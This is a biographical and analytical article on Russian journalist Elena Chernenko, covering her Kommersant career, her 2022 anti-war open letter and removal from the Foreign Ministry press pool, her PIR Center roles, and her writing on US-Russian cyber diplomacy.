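# Elena Chernenko: career at Kommersant, work with the PIR Center, and writing on cyber and AI diplomacy

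## Education and career in journalism

Elena Vladimirovna Chernenko is a Russian journalist who writes about arms control, nuclear non-proliferation and cyber security diplomacy for Kommersant, a Moscow daily newspaper. She has a doctorate in history, has worked in journalism since 2003, and sits on the Executive Board of the PIR Center, a Russian non-governmental think tank on international security. In February 2022 she organised an open letter in which Russian journalists condemned the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry removed her from its pool of reporters the next day, but she kept working for Kommersant.

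Kommersant, founded in 1989, was Russia's first private business news outlet. The billionaire Alisher Usmanov bought it in 2006, and outsiders disagree about how independent it has remained. When the European Union imposed sanctions on Usmanov in February 2022, it argued that the newsroom had lost freedom under his ownership and that the paper had taken a "manifestly pro-Kremlin stance". A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials considered Kommersant one of the most independent publishing companies left in Russia. In *How do Russian journalists work in a time of war?*, Aris (2023) compared the two judgements and firmly agreed with the American officials, though much of the article rests on an interview with Kommersant's own editor-in-chief, Vladimir Zhelonkin.

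By March 2014, Chernenko belonged to the Foreign Ministry pool, the group of accredited reporters who follow the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and have access to official events and press conferences. Officials hold most of the information about arms control, so a place in the pool is very useful to a reporter who covers it.

### Training and first jobs

Chernenko gave the fullest account of her education in March 2014, in *Open Collar with Elena Chernenko*, one of a series of informal portraits from PIR Center. She said she had studied for a year in the United States before entering university in Moscow, where she graduated in history and defended a dissertation for the candidate's degree, the Russian research degree that English-language biographies usually give as a PhD. She did not name the university, but Track Two's *Elena Chernenko*, a speaker biography from an American group that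 promotes unofficial diplomacy, identifies it as Moscow State. Neither *Open Collar* nor any of her published biographies gives the dissertation's subject.

Her first years as a reporter are just as thinly documented. PIR Center's current profile, *Elena Chernenko*, dates the start of her career to 2003. Track Two lists three employers before Kommersant: the Russian edition of Newsweek, the state broadcaster Voice of Russia, and the Moskauer Deutsche Zeitung, a German-language newspaper in Moscow. Chernenko had lived in Germany as a child, which presumably helped her at the German-language paper. The list gives no dates and may not be in chronological order.

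None of these biographies gives the year she joined Kommersant either. The best indication is a February 2022 VICE World News report, *Inside Russian Journalists’ Fight Against Putin’s Invasion of Ukraine*, which credited her with "over a decade" of access to top officials. If that access came with her job at Kommersant, she had joined by early 2012.

Short institutional biographies are weak evidence for questions like this, because organisations often print what the subject sends them and copy it from page to page. The PIR Center's two profiles of Chernenko share nearly all their sentences, so their agreement confirms very little. Such biographies are good for a current job title and a list of memberships. The 2014 interview is much richer, but it is a light-hearted self-description and a better source on how Chernenko thinks about her work than on when she did what.

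### Posts at Kommersant

Chernenko has held at least three titles at Kommersant, and their order is not obvious. The author's note to *Cold War 2.0?* (Chernenko, 2013), an essay for the journal Russia in Global Affairs, lists her as head of the international section. In March 2014, the PIR Center interviewer introduced her as an international columnist (*mezhdunarodny obozrevatel*).

The biographical note on the journal's website is evidence that Chernenko headed the section at some point, but it doesn't establish when. The website probably attaches one biography to all of an author's articles, whatever their date, since the same note appears on an article of hers from 2017. If the note were accurate for April 2013, she would have gone from heading the section to being a columnist eleven months later, an odd step down for someone who had just won the paper's own prize.

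Sources still differed on her title in 2022. Reporting on the same event on the same day, the Moscow Times called her a special correspondent and VICE World News called her head of the foreign desk. MDWiki's *Elena Chernenko (journalist)*, an older copy of her Wikipedia entry, gives both titles. Track Two's page on her has "International Editor" at the top and "special correspondent" in the text underneath. She may have held both posts for a time, since a senior reporter can also run a desk, or some sources may have kept using a title after she had left the post.

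Later pages describe her post more consistently. PIR Center's *Chernenko, Elena V*, which carries a code ending in 11/24 (probably the month and year of its last revision), lists only "special correspondent", as does the think tank's current profile. Rothrock introduced her the same way in *E129*, an undated podcast episode about her route into foreign-affairs journalism. The dated sources place her as a columnist in March 2014 and a special correspondent by February 2022. She probably headed the international section between those dates, though she could have started earlier or finished later.

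### A historian's way of reporting

Chernenko came to newspapers as a historian, and in the PIR Center interview she described this background as an advantage with a drawback. She said she forgets dates and names but remembers the chain of causes behind an event. She had specialised in source criticism, the study of where a document comes from and how far to trust it, and found this especially useful in a job where she deals with a different mix of sources every day, including documents. But she sometimes lacked skills that graduates of journalism faculties had, and she learned the basics at work, making some serious mistakes.

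She recounted one of these in detail. Many years earlier, she had called the Defence Ministry's press service for a comment. A friendly officer explained everything at length, with jokes, and she published his words under his name and position. They had not agreed on the terms of the conversation, and Chernenko did not yet know what *pod istochnik* meant. Russian reporters use the phrase for remarks they may publish but must attribute to an unnamed source. She later heard that the officer's superiors had reprimanded him the next day. She and the officer never spoke again, and she said she has been extremely careful with people's quotations ever since.

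That lesson matters more in her field than in most, because a reporter who alienates a contact at the Defence Ministry has no equivalent institution to call, while a local business reporter can call another company.

Chernenko said that she could not always get the access she needed. Those who did talk to her, she said, usually loved their work and wanted the public account of it to be as accurate as possible, so they would spare a few minutes because they understood that the quality of the article depended on it. This is a rather flattering picture of officials, who also talk to journalists because it suits their ministry, and she did not explain how she allows for that. She wryly called her work "parquet journalism", Russian newsroom slang for covering official meetings and visits, and said that it involved a lot of flying and not much seeing.

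By 2014 she counted cyber security among her favourite subjects, an interest that began with a book by the American author Richard Clarke. She was proudest of winning Kommersant's "Journalist of the Year" award for 2013, an in-house award that shows her standing among colleagues and editors more than in Russian journalism at large. The interview's introduction called her one of the best international journalists in the country, but that praise came from an organisation she was already working with.

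### The open letter of February 2022

Chernenko did not expect Russia's invasion of Ukraine, despite a decade of access to officials and experts in Moscow. On 25 February 2022, the day after it began, she told VICE World News that her conversations with them had left her "pretty sure" the troop build-up was a diplomatic chess game, meant to force Ukraine and NATO into negotiations.

On the morning of the 24th she and a colleague, whom she did not name, wrote a two-sentence open letter. The signatories, as correspondents of Russian media and experts who write on Russian foreign policy, condemned "the military operation launched by the Russian Federation in Ukraine". They wrote that war had never been a method of resolving conflicts and never would be, and that there was no justification for it.

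The wording of Chernenko's letter was restrained by the standards of that fortnight. In *Pleading for Peace*, Smith (2022) examined 45 of the collective letters that Russians wrote against the war, nearly all of them on behalf of a profession. Most addressed President Vladimir Putin directly and typically asked him to halt the fighting, withdraw the troops and negotiate. A few were much sharper. In one, a group of municipal deputies wrote that Putin had made the decision personally and that citizens had given him no mandate for it. Chernenko's letter named no politician, had no addressee and made no requests. It called the event a "military operation" and used the word "war" only in stating a general principle.

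This fits what she told VICE World News: "It's not a radical protest, an anti-government protest." She said the signatories were only stating that they did not support a military operation. MDWiki put the label "antiwar activist" beside her profession, which goes further than anything she claimed for herself.

She first sent the text to five or six journalists who she thought would sign, and it spread quickly. The Moscow Times' *Russian Celebrities, Public Figures Speak Out Against Ukraine War* (2022) counted at least 100 signatures on the 24th, from staff of RBC, Novaya Gazeta, Dozhd, Ekho Moskvy, Snob and The Bell, as well as the state-run news agency TASS and broadcaster RT. VICE World News reported that the number had passed 280 by the end of that day. The Moscow Times reported "more than 200" the following day, which is probably a looser count, since nothing suggests that people were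 withdrawing their names. Smith recorded far more signatures in other professions, with 14,000 scientists and 33,000 IT workers, but those letters had longer to circulate, and few people in Russia write about foreign policy for a living.

VICE World News identified at least three signatories who worked at state outlets, none of whom answered its questions. Alexey Kovalyov, an editor at the independent news site Meduza who had also signed, said that some of their colleagues were already calling on Telegram for them to be fired.

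### Removal from the pool

The ministry removed Chernenko from the pool on Friday, 25 February. She wrote on Telegram that she had lost her place for "unprofessionalism", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Foreign Ministry Ousts Leading Journalist From Pool After Anti-War Letter* (2022). She also said that the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had accused her of having "set people up" and of "hiding behind their backs". Chernenko responded by asking Zakharova not to punish the other signatories.

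Several organisations recorded the case, but it is less well attested than this suggests. The International Press Institute's alert *Journalist barred from Russian Foreign Ministry events over anti-war letter* added that she could no longer attend events held by the ministry or by Lavrov. The entry *Elena Chernenko* in Justice for Journalists' database of attacks on media workers classed the removal as a denial of access to information and gave Novaya Gazeta as its source. Both took the ministry's reason from Chernenko's own account, as the Moscow Times did, and none of the three quoted a statement from the ministry. VICE World News, which interviewed her, attributed the decision to "the Kremlin", apparently as shorthand for the government.

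There is little reason to doubt that Chernenko was removed, since she announced it publicly at once and named a serving official who could have contradicted her. The exact wording is less certain, because "unprofessionalism" and the remarks about hiding behind other people's backs come from her account of one side of a conversation. Zakharova may have put the case differently or at greater length.

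Within weeks of Chernenko's letter, in March 2022, Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "fake" information about the war, which made publishing a letter like hers far more dangerous. Smith described people hurrying to take their anti-war texts off the internet. Aris cited Chernenko's removal as an example of pressure that stops short of prosecution. Ivan Safronov, a former defence reporter at Kommersant, faced much harsher treatment. The authorities arrested him in 2020 on espionage charges over reporting that he said drew on public information, and a court sentenced him to 22 years in September 2022. Kommersant's editorial staff published a letter in his support within days.

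Chernenko kept her job at Kommersant. Aris noted in August 2023 that she was still writing for the paper, and the PIR Center profile still lists her as a special correspondent there in 2026. Zhelonkin told Aris that the sanctions on Usmanov had also made it harder to reach foreign sources and attend international events, and in July 2023 the paper could not get any reporters accredited to the NATO summit in Vilnius. None of these accounts reports that the Foreign Ministry restored her place in the pool, or describes how much contact she kept with individual officials, who can take a reporter's call even if she is not on the list for the minister's press conferences.

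## Articles on cyber and AI diplomacy

In her 2014 interview with the PIR Center, Chernenko described the Richard Clarke book that had drawn her to cyber security as a "scare book" (*kniga-strashilka*) about the cyberwars of the future, and said that a passage on a self-igniting toaster had particularly impressed her. She did not give the title, but it was very probably *Cyber War*, which Clarke, formerly the White House's lead official on cyber security, wrote with Robert Knake. The toaster fits, since a writer for The American Prospect joked that the book's lesson was that "your toaster will, in fact, kill you". A catalogue entry from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center dates the book to 2010, which also fits her recollection of reading it a few years before the interview.

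The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Book Review*, complained of the book's "hyperbole and fear-mongering", and Chernenko's own label suggests that she did not take every scenario in it literally. She told the interviewer that she could probably write about cyber security every day, but wondered who would read it. Her long articles on the subject appeared in publications for people who already follow diplomacy, where finding readers was less of a worry. They have little to do with burning appliances and are mostly about why governments cannot agree on rules.

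### Two meanings of security

In *Cold War 2.0?*, her April 2013 essay for Russia in Global Affairs, Chernenko argued that Russia and the United States feared different things. American officials worried about criminals, terrorists and foreign armies breaking into computer systems. Russian officials worried most about "information confrontation", the use of the internet to turn a population against its government. The Arab Spring, in which protesters organised through Facebook and Twitter, had made this a priority in Moscow. She noted that many commentators later concluded that social networks had been a tool of the uprisings rather than their cause, but reported, without endorsing the view, that most Russian government and security officials believed the West had orchestrated the uprisings.

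The American and Russian governments used different terms because they feared different things. The United States spoke of "cyber security", meaning the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia spoke of "international information security", which also covers hostile content. Both terms cover a virus that shuts down a power station, but only the Russian one covers a foreign campaign of posts urging people to demonstrate, which an American official might well call free speech.

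In September 2011 Russia set out its view in two drafts for the United Nations. The first, a code of conduct submitted with China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, called on states to fight the spread of information that inspires terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that undermines stability in other countries. Two weeks later, at a meeting of security chiefs from 52 countries in Yekaterinburg, Russian officials presented the second, a convention drafted by their Security Council and Foreign Ministry. The drafts listed threats ranging from attacks on critical government structures to disinformation that erodes "traditional cultural, moral, ethical, and aesthetic values". States would give up the military use of cyberspace and stop interfering in one another's affairs online, and each would govern its own part of the internet under national law.

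The convention also prohibited states from restricting their citizens' access to information, except "for the protection of national and public security". Chernenko called this an important proviso. Such a broad exception would let a government block almost anything it called a danger.

The United States and its NATO allies saw the drafts as an attempt by a weaker party to constrain a stronger one. American officials called a ban on offensive cyber technology "unrealistic", because treaties like the one on nuclear non-proliferation would be of little use in cyberspace. They considered the sovereignty clauses a cover for censorship, and Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, said that this approach would be disastrous for internet freedom. They also saw no need for new treaties when governments could adapt existing ones, such as the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Russia had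 refused to join.

By the end of 2012, the disagreement had split countries into two blocs. At a telecommunications conference in Dubai that December, Russia and its allies tried to move some powers over the internet from ICANN, the American-based body that assigns domain names, to the UN and national governments. At the end of the conference, 89 countries signed a treaty that partly reflected the Russian proposals, and 55 opposed it. Chernenko called the result a tie and expected trench warfare to continue.

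### One word in June 2012

The dispute over terms had already blocked an agreement that was ready for Presidents Putin and Obama to sign in June 2012, on the sidelines of the G20 summit in Mexico. It covered cooperation in cyberspace and confidence-building measures between the two countries. The negotiators had avoided choosing between the rival terms by writing "security in the use of information and communication technologies". At the last minute, according to Chernenko, the American side asked to remove the word "use". Russia refused, and the presidents did not sign the agreement.

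Deleting "use" changes what has to be secure. Without the word, the phrase refers to the technology, so an agreement on its security is about keeping intruders out of computers. Including "use" extends the agreement to what people do with the technology, so a government could invoke the agreement against propaganda that damages no computer. Chernenko explained that for Russia the whole point was who may use these technologies, how, and with what aim. The supposedly neutral wording was therefore much closer to the Russian concept than to the American one, which may be why the Americans balked at it.

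The failure hindered plans by Russia and the United States to exchange information and set up crisis hotlines. Chernenko, giving her own opinion, called these plans fundamentally important because the source of a cyberattack is so hard to trace. A Chinese hacker in an internet café in New Zealand could attack American sites through Russian infrastructure, and both Washington and Moscow had reserved the right to answer a cyberattack as they would a conventional one. With a hotline, the United States would at least have to ask Russia for an explanation before retaliating. She did not discuss why the United States would believe the answer, though even an answer it didn't believe would allow some delay.

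She named no source for the story of the last-minute demand, and a Russian negotiator would have had good reason to tell it this way. But she blamed both sides. One day, she wrote, the United States might ask for a paragraph on human rights, and the next Russia would insist on sovereignty, sometimes "to the point of absurdity". She still thought a breakthrough was possible. Two months after the essay appeared, the two countries signed a set of cyber agreements. She later noted in a chapter for the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) that these avoided the question of content entirely.

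### The UN expert group and the trouble with arms control

In *Political Cyberwar on the Doorstep*, Chernenko (2017) was more pessimistic than she had been four years earlier. She recounted that in 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned the UN Secretary-General that cyber weapons could be as devastating as weapons of mass destruction. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a Russian resolution on the subject and approved an updated version every year afterward. Chernenko saw this as a ritual with no practical effect.

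The UN Group of Governmental Experts (UN GGE), set up in 2004, looked more promising. Its first chairman was Andrei Krutskikh, who later became Putin's envoy on international information security. The group spent several years disputing terminology and procedure before agreeing in 2015 on a report on basic principles for state behavior in cyberspace. In Chernenko's summary, states would use cyber technologies only for peaceful purposes and leave one another's critical infrastructure alone, including nuclear power plants, banks and transport control systems. They would also stop planting malicious code in their IT products, refrain from accusing each other of cyberattacks, and act against hackers operating from or through their territory.

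This makes the report sound more ambitious than her later description does. In the EUISS chapter she counted eleven norms, and described the one on infrastructure as a promise not to conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages it. The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" make it easier for a state to deny responsibility. Her examples there don't include the promises of purely peaceful use and of no accusations.

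The report was not binding. Russia hoped that the General Assembly would endorse it in 2017, but Chernenko pointed out that Assembly resolutions are only advisory. The expert group met again that June but could not agree on further steps.

Chernenko believed that only binding restrictions, like those on weapons of mass destruction, would make cyberspace safer, but she explained why nobody should expect them soon. Nuclear missiles are hard to hide, so the parties to a treaty can check how many the other side has. If someone launches one, it is also fairly easy to establish where it came from and who is responsible. A government can easily conceal malware and use it through computers in other countries, so a state that broke a cyber treaty might never be caught.

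Her argument works better against a ban on owning cyber weapons than against rules like those in the 2015 report, which restrict what states may attack. States can enforce a promise not to attack power plants without inspecting anyone's stockpile. They only need to identify the attacker, which is difficult but sometimes possible, as events the following year showed.

She also argued that no cyber power, including Russia, felt much need for an agreement, whatever its politicians said in public. Armed forces had high hopes for cyber weapons. In its 2015 strategy, the Pentagon expected them to disable an enemy's command systems, and Russia and China were counting on them too. Intelligence services had even less reason to hold back. Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed the American operations, and although much less was known about the Russian and Chinese ones, she had little doubt that those services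 also used the technology as fully as they could. She thought the United States was well ahead in using it for politics and diplomacy, reaching foreign dissidents through social networks and online games.

This was Chernenko's own judgement, and she quoted no official who shared it. It is hard to reconcile with the Russian government's view of itself as the country that had been calling for restraint since 1998. It also differs from her 2013 explanation, which was that the obstacle was a dispute over definitions. Skilful drafting may resolve such a dispute, as it nearly did in Mexico, but it will not help if governments simply want to keep their weapons. She never compared the two explanations, and there is probably some truth in both.

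### The Democratic Party hack

The same essay covered the best-known cyberattack of the period, the 2016 breach of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. Hackers took several thousand emails from the committee's servers, and WikiLeaks published them. The emails showed senior party figures favouring Hillary Clinton over her rival Bernie Sanders, and the committee's chairwoman resigned. CrowdStrike, a security company that the Democrats hired to investigate, found two groups of intruders, which it called Fancy Bear and Cozy Bear, and linked both to Russian intelligence. On 7 October the US government formally accused Russia's senior leadership of authorising the attacks.

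Chernenko wrote that the Russian services were capable of it and may well have had an interest in it, since Russia "obviously preferred to see Trump win and Clinton lose". But she found CrowdStrike's arguments insufficient for a firm conclusion, and doubted that anyone would ever reach an unequivocal one. She took the same view of the theft of athletes' data from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). Russia had dismissed the American accusations as "nonsense", and its Foreign Ministry had said there was no documentary evidence for them. She reported this without endorsing it, and went well beyond the official line by conceding the motive.

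The essay is dated 13 February 2017, but she probably finished it some months earlier. She wrote that more American sanctions might be coming, although Obama had already imposed them at the end of December, and she did not mention the public assessment that US intelligence released on 6 January. Her verdict therefore probably reflects the evidence available in late 2016.

That evidence later became much stronger. In July 2018 a US grand jury indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the hack. The indictment named the officers and their units and described who had done what, including sending the deceptive emails that let the hackers in. These were still accusations, and the officers were out of reach of American courts, but they were more specific than CrowdStrike's inference about the groups involved. The EUISS volume recorded that in October 2018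 the United States, the Netherlands and Britain jointly attributed the WADA hack to the GRU as well. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, treats it as established that a group linked to the GRU and another linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service both broke into the Democratic committee, possibly without knowing about each other. Chernenko was reasonable to ask for more information in 2016, but she was too pessimistic about getting it.

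Writers outside Moscow shared her caution. In another chapter of the EUISS volume, they also described attribution as ultimately a political decision and complained that governments had seldom published strong evidence against Russia.

Chernenko applied it unevenly, which is harder to defend. In 2013 she stated flatly that the United States was the first country to use cyber weapons, relying mainly on a book by the New York Times correspondent David Sanger about Stuxnet, the virus that slowed Iran's nuclear programme. Four years later she wrote that the 2007 attacks on Estonia had stalled a few websites for a few hours, and that there were "certain suspicions" about a pro-Kremlin youth movement. In the EUISS volume, Piret Pernik described three weeks of attacks, some of them sophisticated and aimed at telecommunications networks, and noted that a member of that movement had admitted responsibility.

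### The 2018 chapter on Russian diplomacy

Chernenko's chapter in that volume, *Hacks, Leaks and Disruptions* (Chaillot Paper 148, October 2018), is her most systematic account of the subject. It describes what Russia tried to achieve internationally and why it failed. She writes that Russia at first wanted to prevent an arms race in cyberspace, but that this was no longer realistic by the time the UN expert group began work in 2004, because all the major players, Russia included, were developing military capabilities. Moscow's new principle, as she put it, was "if you can't prevent it, try to regulate it".

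In the EUISS chapter, Chernenko was more direct about Russian motives than she had been in 2013. She wrote that the aim of the 2011 drafts was to protect the Russian political system from outside manipulation. In her account, this required stricter domestic laws, such as a 2012 law that let the authorities shut down certain websites without a trial, and international agreements that would legitimise a government's right to make such rules. American critics had suspected for years that the treaties and the domestic controls were connected. Chernenko agreed, but she presented the fear of outside manipulation as sincere, while the critics saw it as a pretext.

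Russia made progress most easily with governments that shared its outlook. The members of the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a Russian-led military alliance, "eagerly" supported Russia's initiatives, and at a 2013 round table their representatives complained of losing an information war to the West. From 2015 Russia also signed bilateral cyber agreements with China, India, South Africa, Belarus and Cuba.

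In 2017 Moscow proposed an agreement with the United States on preventing dangerous military activities in cyberspace, modelled on a 1972 US-Soviet accord on avoiding naval incidents at sea. Washington agreed to consultations in Geneva, then postponed them the day before they were due to start in late February 2018. Chernenko suggested that the American investigations into Russian election meddling might explain the hesitation. Moscow had also proposed that the two countries promise not to interfere in each other's politics, but the US administration declined. The American ambassador, Jon Huntsman, indicated that cyber consultations might resume if Russia stayed out of the November 2018 elections. Russian officials refused to discuss a one-sided guarantee because they denied ever having interfered.

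The EUISS chapter draws on several of her Kommersant articles from 2017 and 2018. One of them is its only source for an internal document of the Russian Security Council, which listed Germany, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea as countries to approach for further agreements. Outsiders cannot easily check such a document, but few Western specialists could have reported it. She did not expect quick results because several of these countries had accused Russia of meddling. Germany had already cancelled one round of consultations over an attack on its foreign ministry, which it blamed on a hacker group backed by the Russian government.

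Her description of Russia's objection to the Budapest Convention had also changed. In 2013 Chernenko wrote that Russia objected to a provision allowing one country's security services to "infiltrate" another's cyberspace without telling the local authorities. In the EUISS chapter she wrote that the objection was to cross-border access to publicly available stored data during criminal investigations, without prior authorisation. This sounds closer to reading a website than to the espionage her earlier wording suggested. Russia wanted the clause changed or, preferably, a new treaty, and had presented a draft of one in 2017.

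Chernenko ended the chapter with what she called an irony. As threats grew, more Western countries had begun to ask for regulation and the right to control information within their borders, in language that resembled Russia's, but relations had become so bad that a global consensus was extremely difficult, "if not impossible". The convergence is plausible, but her evidence was thin. She cited a call by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for rules to protect civilians from electronic warfare. Guterres was talking about attacks on military systems and power grids, which even the narrower American idea of cyber security covers.

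### Artificial intelligence

There is little firm evidence that Chernenko has written about AI. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026), a report on the Geneva talks about lethal autonomous weapons, covers a subject close to hers, but her authorship is unconfirmed. Several dozen countries at the talks wanted a new protocol to restrict or ban weapons that can strike a target without a human decision. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that called this premature, and on 21 November 2026 the conference postponed the question until 2028. Chernenko had argued in 2017 that Russia and the United States were also, in practice, on the same side over binding limits on cyber weapons.

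## The PIR Center, expert dialogues and policy proposals

Chernenko attended the PIR Center's Summer School in 2012 and later helped to govern the think tank. In March 2014 she told the center that she had worked with it for about two years, but had only really got to know it at the Summer School. She took leave from Kommersant to attend, and said she did not regret spending her holiday on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and missile defence. By 2014 she belonged to a PIR Center working group on international information security and global internet governance.

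Vladimir Orlov founded the PIR Center in Moscow in 1994. Its staff research arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, train young specialists and organise meetings between Russian and foreign experts. In a PIR Center (2019) statement, Orlov called it a "research boutique" and said he wanted small meetings of experts and officials rather than crowded conferences.

PIR Center describes itself as independent and non-governmental. That is accurate about its legal form, but its political independence from the state is harder to judge. In an overview of its US–Russian work written after the invasion of Ukraine, it describes its current unofficial diplomacy as "based on the position and priorities of the Russian Foreign Ministry". The projects in which Chernenko took part in 2017 and 2018 had American co-organisers and many American members, so the ministry's priorities can't have determined everything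 about them.

### Posts at the PIR Center and SVOP

PIR Center calls the Executive Board its highest authority. The board meets once a year to approve the accounts and budget, appoint an auditor and choose a director when a term ends. Chernenko was a member by May 2019, the date of the earliest report that lists her. She attended the late-2024 meeting, where, according to PIR Center (2024), the board unanimously reappointed Orlov as director for another five years and adopted his plan to restructure the organisation. She also attended the meeting on 13 October 2025, when the board unanimously adopted a programme for 2026 and 2027 (PIR Center, 2025). Because these votes were unanimous, the board probably approves Orlov's plans more often than it changes them.

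The other members at the 2025 meeting included two retired generals, a manager from the state nuclear company Rosatom and an official of Defenders of the Fatherland, a state foundation for veterans of the war in Ukraine. The PIR Center evidently did not drop Chernenko for organising the open letter against that war.

She also co-chairs the Trialogue Club International, a discussion club whose president is Orlov. The earliest dated source for this post is a June 2021 brochure (Trialogue Club International, 2021), and the club still listed her in December 2024 (Trialogue Club International, 2024). It meets about four times a year in or near Moscow, usually with 20 to 30 people, for a speech, questions and informal discussion. People join by invitation or on a recommendation, which a co-chair can give. Individual membership for 2025 cost 65,900 roubles, plus an entrance fee. PIR Center (2025)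 counted 126 sessions since 1993 and said that most participants came from embassies, military missions and international organisations in Moscow, while the speakers were leading Russian experts and senior Foreign Ministry officials.

The club gives a diplomatic correspondent useful access to officials. Its speakers between 2022 and 2024 included Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control. Chernenko continued to co-chair the club after the ministry removed her from its press pool in February 2022, so she kept some contact with ministry officials. But a private talk to diplomats does not replace a press conference, where a reporter can quote the answers.

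Sources give different but compatible descriptions of her position in the Council on Foreign and Defense Policy (SVOP), a Russian association of foreign-policy experts, officials and journalists. One PIR Center profile calls her a member, while another and her Track Two biography call her a member of the board. The OSCE's *Presentation of Speakers and Moderators*, a set of biographies for a media-freedom conference, calls her a member of the presidium. The presidium is SVOP's leading body, and everyone on it is also a member of the association. An English-language biographer could easily translate "presidium" as "board".

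The OSCE biography dates from late 2019 or the first half of 2020, so she had joined the presidium by then. Her other biographies leave open when she joined Kommersant, but this one dates it to 2010, after four years as head of the foreign-policy department at the Russian edition of Newsweek. It lists her as deputy head of the foreign desk and as one of the Munich Security Conference's young leaders, chosen in 2015. Maria Zakharova, the ministry spokeswoman who later accused her of hiding behind her colleagues' backs, spoke at the same conference.

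### Dialogues with American experts

Chernenko's best-documented dialogue is the US–Russian Working Group on Strategic Stability and De-escalation, which the PIR Center set up in 2017 with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. Orlov chaired it with the American centre's director, William Potter. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded its two sessions, in 2017 and 2018. Margoev (2019), in *Pursuing Enhanced Strategic Stability Through Russia-U.S. Dialogue*, summarised the discussions and listed Chernenko among the group's 24 ordinary members. Two others were serving Russian diplomats. Specialists often call a dialogue with this mix of members "track 1.5", halfway between official talks and a track-two dialogue among private citizens.

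Margoev took sole responsibility for the recommendations in his report, and the organisers didn't ask members to agree to them. Chernenko's own contribution was a policy memo in July 2018.

Track Two's *The Third Bomb and How We Prevent It* (2021) gives the programme of a March 2021 online conference on nuclear weapons, which had three 90-minute sessions. Chernenko was one of four experts who opened the second day by discussing regional dangers in the North Pacific, the Middle East and Europe. The chief executive of the Burning Man festival then joined them to talk about what private citizens could do, because the organisers wanted ideas from outside the nuclear field.

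Track Two's *Nuclear Threat Conference Report* (2021) thanks her among the participants in this conference and a follow-up in California that April. It lists the participants in both together, so she may have attended only the first. The participants worried most about an accident or miscalculation between governments that no longer trusted each other, and they thought computer systems made this worse. The report does not attribute these points to individual speakers.

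The evidence for another group is weaker. AALEP's *New US-Russia Working Group*, an undated web page from a Brussels lobbyists' association, lists Chernenko among 25 "Russian influencers" but names no organiser and says the group's mandate was still under discussion. The page shows that somebody wanted her in such a group, but it doesn't establish that the group ever met.

Chernenko seems to enjoy this side of her work. Her interview with the Vladimir Mezentsev School of Journalism is titled "Working with experts is useful and terribly interesting". Her role is also unusual for a reporter, because she proposes policies in the field she covers and helps govern an organisation whose experts are natural sources for her articles.

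### The June 2013 agreements

Chernenko (2018) wrote the short working-group memo *Cyber Space* for the summit between Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump in Helsinki on 16 July 2018. It began with the agreements that Russia and the United States had signed in June 2013, the first of their kind between any two governments. The agreements created three channels of communication to keep a cyber incident from growing into a larger conflict.

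One channel linked the White House and the Kremlin. Another linked the two national computer emergency response teams, which deal with malicious software and intrusions. The third, which Chernenko considered the most important, ran through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The two governments had set up these centers in the 1980s to notify each other of missile launches and similar events, and they are staffed around the clock. A separate working group would look for ways to move from managing crises to cooperation.

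The agreements had hardly any time to work. Within a week of the signing, Edward Snowden landed in Moscow after revealing details of American surveillance, and Barack Obama later cancelled a summit with Putin. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the working group ended along with the presidential commission it belonged to. Officials still met informally, but without a mandate or results. In Hamburg in July 2017, Trump and Putin announced a new mechanism for consultations, but Washington abandoned it two days later.

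Chernenko's memo gives the events in the correct order but is guarded about their causes. She writes that "the crisis around Ukraine and Crimea erupted" without mentioning who had sent troops there, but she clearly attributes the cancellations to the United States. The communication channels survived, though she noted that little information was available about how well they worked. American press reports describe one use, on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a message through the nuclear centres warning Russia not to interfere in the presidential election.

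### An attack under a false flag

Chernenko wanted to revive the dialogue mainly because a third party could start a war. A terrorist group or another government could shut down part of the American power grid and leave traces that point to Russia. Investigators might need weeks to discover the deception, while the US president would be under pressure to react at once. As she had in 2013, she favoured direct channels through which the two sides could talk before either retaliated.

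Margoev cited this part of her memo and connected it with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review had left open a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. He also explained that governments don't announce how large a cyberattack they would tolerate because an adversary could then attack just below that threshold without fear. The risk of keeping it secret is that an adversary may cross it by mistake.

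A deception of the kind Chernenko described had occurred only five months earlier. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Within weeks, researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company that had an employee in the working group, showed that someone had forged the clues. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The case supports her point that first impressions can mislead. But investigators detected the forgery quickly, and the officers charged were Russian, whereas in her scenario Russia is either the victim or wrongly accused.

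Other experts continued to work on the nuclear side of the problem. *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a dialogue in 2020 and 2021 in which American and Russian specialists worked through possible crises and how they might escalate.

### The two steps in the memo

Chernenko proposed that Washington and Moscow give the bilateral cyber group announced in 2017 a chance. She wrote that it would not need a strict mandate as long as officials began discussing difficult issues to see whether they could restore any trust. She acknowledged the objection, which Margoev also recorded from the group's discussions, that no new agreement was possible after Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

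Her first answer was that Russia had accusations of its own, and that Snowden's documents supported them. Grievances on both sides are hardly a reason to expect either to keep a bargain. Her second, better answer was the agreement Obama reached with Xi Jinping in 2015, after coming close to imposing sanctions on China over the theft of industrial secrets. But the Chinese case was easier than the Russian one. The United States had a credible threat of sanctions, and it gave up little by promising not to steal secrets for its own companies, since it maintained that it didn't do so. Even then, by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

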